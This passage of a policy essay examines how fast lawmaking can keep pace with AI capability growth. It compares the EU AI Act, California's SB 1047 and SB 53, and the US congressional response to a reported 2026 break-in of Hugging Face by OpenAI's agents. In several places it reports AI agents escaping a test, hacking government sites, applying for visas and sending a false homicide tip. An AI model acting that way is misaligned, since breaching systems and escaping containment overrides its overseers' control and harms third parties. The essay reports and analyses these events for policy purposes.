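The formula treats the doubling time as known and constant. *METR have released time horizons 1.1* notes that when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, that revision raises the calculated growth from about 21-fold to 48-fold, although the models had not changed.

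AI capability could also start growing faster while a legislature is at work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's entire research staff in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Their previous forecast was later, and they revised it partly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. If the new forecast is right, a law begun in December 2026 with a 24-month delay would take effect after the change it was meant to govern.

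The formula may instead exaggerate how much AI capability grows during a delay, because time horizons measure success on well-defined tests. Naam argues that AI's ability to do real work inside companies is growing much more slowly. With a doubling time of 14 months, a two-year delay would allow only 3.3-fold growth. Fithian's results also imply that an 11-fold increase can be a large or small advance, depending on where it starts.

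The level C may be out of date. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and notes that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. A company may have a stronger, unreleased model when a legislature reads the latest figure.

More importantly, the formula includes the drawbacks of waiting but none of its benefits. A government that waits learns which dangers are real and which rules work, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. A law written in 2019, when the best model could do tasks that take a person two seconds, would probably have regulated the wrong things. People also have some protection before a new law applies, because courts and regulators can use existing laws and companies can improve their own safeguards.

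Delay matters most if something irreversible happens before the rules apply. Otherwise, a late law can still cover the much more capable systems that exist by then. The growth factor therefore measures how much technology advances during lawmaking, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the delay causes.

### Europe: a law that was already under way

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. No AI disaster prompted the proposal. It sorted AI by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing. It had no specific provisions for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

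EU member states had been discussing how the AI Act should treat general-purpose AI since 2021, and their joint text of 6 December 2022, agreed within a week of ChatGPT's release, already covered it. ChatGPT seems to have made the subject more important. In June 2023, the European Parliament added much more detailed duties for developers of general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on the final law that December, and the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025.

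This fits Kingdon's theory well. A demonstration drew attention to a problem while legislators were already considering a bill, so they could add rules to that bill. The rules still took 32 months, and would presumably have come much later if legislators had started from nothing in December 2022.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026, after companies complained about the burden and officials fell behind with technical standards. The law survived, but enthusiasm for it declined as the difficulty of carrying it out became clearer, which fits Downs's theory.

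### California: a weaker bill without a disaster

SB 1047, a bill introduced in February 2024, was California's first attempt at a law on advanced AI. It would have required developers of very expensive models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

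In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He also wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. So a politician can support planning for future risks and still reject a particular bill. AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill, so the message may not give all of his reasons.

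A year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, the law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report incidents within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires similar plans and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

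No AI disaster occurred between the veto and SB 53. AI had become more capable, but the proposal had also changed. An expert group that Newsom appointed had recommended transparency, and the new bill dropped the most controversial requirements, which made it easier for companies to accept. California shows that a law can pass without a focusing event if it requires less of companies. A stricter law may need such an event to overcome opposition.

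### What governments did after the break-in

Members of Congress responded within days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 23 July, lawmakers unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same day, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers. Its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so they did not have to invent a policy after the break-in.

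More proposals followed. In August, a Democratic congressman wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill on security standards for agents. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that senators were demanding information from OpenAI.

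Warnings from insiders also influenced Congress. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, three senators began work on a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said the resignation was a large part of the motivation. If they are right, one employee's statement moved these senators more than a break-in by hundreds of agents did, which is consistent with the event-and-cue account.

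None of this had produced a federal law on advanced AI by late November. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation.

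The results outside Congress were mixed. The table separates measures with legal force from promises and proposals.

| Measure, 2026 | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (September) | Set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors | Enacted |
| Seven California laws on data centres (September) | Regulate their use of energy and water | Enacted |
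| Local ballot measures on data centres (November) | Restrict construction in various ways | Voters approved nearly all |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September) | States a shared position of 20 governments and the EU | Declared |
| White House accord with AI companies (September) | Promises internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Federal practices for AI incidents (October) | Advise developers on limiting and monitoring agents | Voluntary |
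| Paris Call (November) | Promises shared alerts, and outside testing "where appropriate" | Declared |
| FRONTIER Act, "kill switch" bill and others | Would require audits or allow shutdowns | Proposed |
| Dario Amodei's plan (November) | Would let the government block risky training | Proposed |

California's laws on evaluators and auditors are the clearest case of binding rules on AI itself, but the break-in probably didn't cause them. Both bills dated from 2025 and would have reached the governor at about that time anyway under the state's legislative calendar.

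The international declarations committed governments to little. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists the Call for Control among September's developments. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call two months later. According to The Next Web, it contained no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Local votes on data centres produced the fastest binding results. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and the industry won only one. Voters could act without waiting for Congress, and they could see what they were voting on. But a town that refuses a data centre mainly changes where a company builds, and doesn't require anyone to test a model or contain an agent.

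### Did a window open?

By Kingdon's theory, Congress had a recognised problem and finished proposals in September, but the political situation blocked them. The election partly changed that situation. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule, a bill that every Democrat supports would still need four Republican senators. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

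Disputes over which committee is in charge could also end the chance to pass AI laws. Some future committee chairs lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that attributes the slow progress to such disputes and to the pace of legislating. These disputes have little to do with how members judge AI's risks, because members could all accept that AI is becoming more capable and still disagree about which committee should write the law.

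It is too early to call the break-in a failed focusing event. Congress took 17 months to pass its law after the Exxon Valdez spill, and less than five months have passed since July 2026. But AI could advance a long way in another year. If its doubling time is seven months, it would grow fivefold in 17 months, and the rules would then need more time to take effect.

Some authorities did not wait for new laws. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, and Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Existing law shortens the delay considerably, but a judge applying a hacking law has limited power to address a danger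 that lawmakers never considered.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes acted before a growing danger did great visible harm. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They acted largely on forecasts of skin cancer and other damage decades ahead.

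The case is only partly one of foresight. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Researchers had not yet established the cause when governments signed the protocol, and negotiators tried to keep the unexplained finding out of their calculations. But the finding made the danger much easier to imagine, because people could see a "hole" on a satellite image, even though it had not hurt anyone they knew.

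Several other conditions helped. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits. American producers already faced restrictions at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Chemists had promising substitutes, so consumers could expect to keep their refrigerators. The treaty also gave poorer countries more time to comply and restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

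The protocol was also easy to correct. Governments had to review it regularly as the science improved, and could tighten limits on gases it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. By 1990 they had agreed to phase out the main CFCs. They could therefore start with cautious limits and strengthen them later, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

AI shares some of these conditions. Few companies train the most advanced models, and several of their leaders have asked for rules. The main difference is in the substitutes. A new coolant can keep food cold without damaging the ozone layer, but the ability that lets an AI repair software also helps it find weaknesses to attack, so limiting the danger may mean giving up some of the benefit. Another difference is that countries see AI as a source of military and economic power.

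The other difference is speed. The protocol came 13 years after the first warning. If AI's time horizons double every seven months, they would double 22 times in 13 years.

### Do warning incidents lead to good laws?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough for society to recover. Examples from other fields, including the oil spill law, give the idea some support. An incident can also improve a proposal. The push to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act came after agents escaped from a test, which suggests the incident revealed a gap in the bill.

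*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot by itself would not slow a race between AI developers. The 2025 paper models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone. The core of the argument can be written simply. Let D be the cost of a disaster, p the chance that a developer avoids one if it wins, and q the chance that its rival does. Then

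extra expected damage if the rival wins = (p − q) × D

If the two are equally careful, the difference is zero however large D is, so a warning shot that makes both fear disaster more gives neither a new reason to let the other win. If each believes it is more careful than the other, a higher D makes winning seem more important, and the race speeds up.

Events in September 2026 count somewhat against this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace after the summer's incidents, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a time. The model leaves out many possible reasons for this, such as lawsuits, employees who might resign and the hope of avoiding stricter laws. But Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the call without making similar commitments, so the pressure to compete hadn't gone away. According to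 the paper, a warning shot should work if it leads governments to change the incentives, for instance by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Senator Josh Hawley suggested such a rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", at a hearing on the break-in.

People may also respond to an incident with denial. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, blamed Democrats for rising concern, and later that month signed the voluntary accord with the companies. People who distrust the source of a warning may see an incident as a publicity stunt or a political attack. A dramatic incident can then deepen existing divisions, as extreme weather may deepen divisions over climate change.

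Repeated incidents might also stop alarming people. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a government website and sent a false homicide tip in Philadelphia, and OpenAI had disclosed another hack of an Australian government site. Each disclosure could add to the case for a law, or people could start to see misbehaving agents as an ordinary nuisance, like spam. No one seems to have measured which is happening.

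People who fear hasty rules can point to Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991. Parliament passed it within months of several widely reported attacks, and critics have complained ever since that it bans certain breeds instead of dealing with how owners keep their dogs. A law written just after an AI incident might prevent a repeat of that incident but neglect other dangers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, such a law might regulate how companies isolate agents during tests but do nothing about criminals who use AI.

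The quality of the law probably depends a good deal on whether a good proposal exists before the incident. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had one when the break-in happened, and the oil spill law drew on years of earlier bills. The objection that a warning may never come is harder to answer. In many industries small accidents precede large ones, but a government that plans to wait for a small accident is assuming that AI will follow the same pattern.

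### Deciding in advance what triggers a rule

A legislature could avoid part of the delay by passing a law before anyone needs it and specifying what would trigger it. For example, the law could require outside testing and strict containment once a model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert a month. If those duties began three months after a model reached that level, AI would improve by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 before they took effect, compared with 11 to 64 if the legislature started work on the law only at that point.

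Such a law could appeal to people who disagree about where AI is heading. Those who think progress will soon stop can expect the duties never to apply, so they have little reason to oppose them, while those who expect rapid progress get rules that are ready in time. They don't have to agree on a forecast, only on what society should do if AI gains a certain ability. The public seems open to this. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, though agree-or-disagree questions tend to overstate support.

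Much depends on the type of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Developers know it in advance | Capability can rise without more computing power |
| Measured capability | Length of hacking tasks that a model completes | Closest to the danger | Hard to measure reliably |
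| Harm or imminent harm | Anthropic's draft bill | Hard to dismiss as speculation | Comes very late |

Anthropic circulated its draft among a few congressional offices in October 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, it would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the thresholds.

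A trigger of this kind gives up most of the advantage of deciding early, because by the time a risk is imminent, a court may have days to act and the developer may hold the evidence. Amodei's November proposals appear to go further, since they would let the government block risky training. They also include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. That is also a capability trigger, but someone would have to define "much stronger".

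Another option is to agree in advance on what counts as an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers do this before releasing a system. They would promptly notify a government agency of any incident, and the agency would contain it, investigate with extensive access to the system and use the findings to prevent others. The plan borrows from industries where security is critical. It would help governments learn from small failures, but developers might define incidents narrowly, so an agency would have to check their definitions.

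Measurement is the main obstacle to capability triggers. In the full title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues write that AI's capabilities "are getting harder to measure". ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The larger possible error, 2.3-fold, equals more than eight months of progress if time horizons double every seven months. A company could therefore argue in good faith that its model was months away from a threshold while a regulator argued that the model had already passed it. Developers would also have a financial reason to test less thoroughly near the threshold.

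Legislators could allow for delays and measurement error by setting the trigger well below the level of capability that worries them. Suppose the duties take six months to apply and measurements could understate capability by a factor of 2.3. The trigger should then be about 4 times lower than the dangerous level if capability doubles every seven months, and about 6.5 times lower if it doubles every four. Some harmless models would then face the rules too.

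The threshold would also need regular revision, as the limits in the Montreal Protocol did, because tests go out of date and researchers learn which abilities matter. But revisions can weaken a law as well as strengthen it. When a valuable model approaches the threshold, its developer will have a strong reason to ask for a higher one, and by then the alarm that helped the law pass may have faded.
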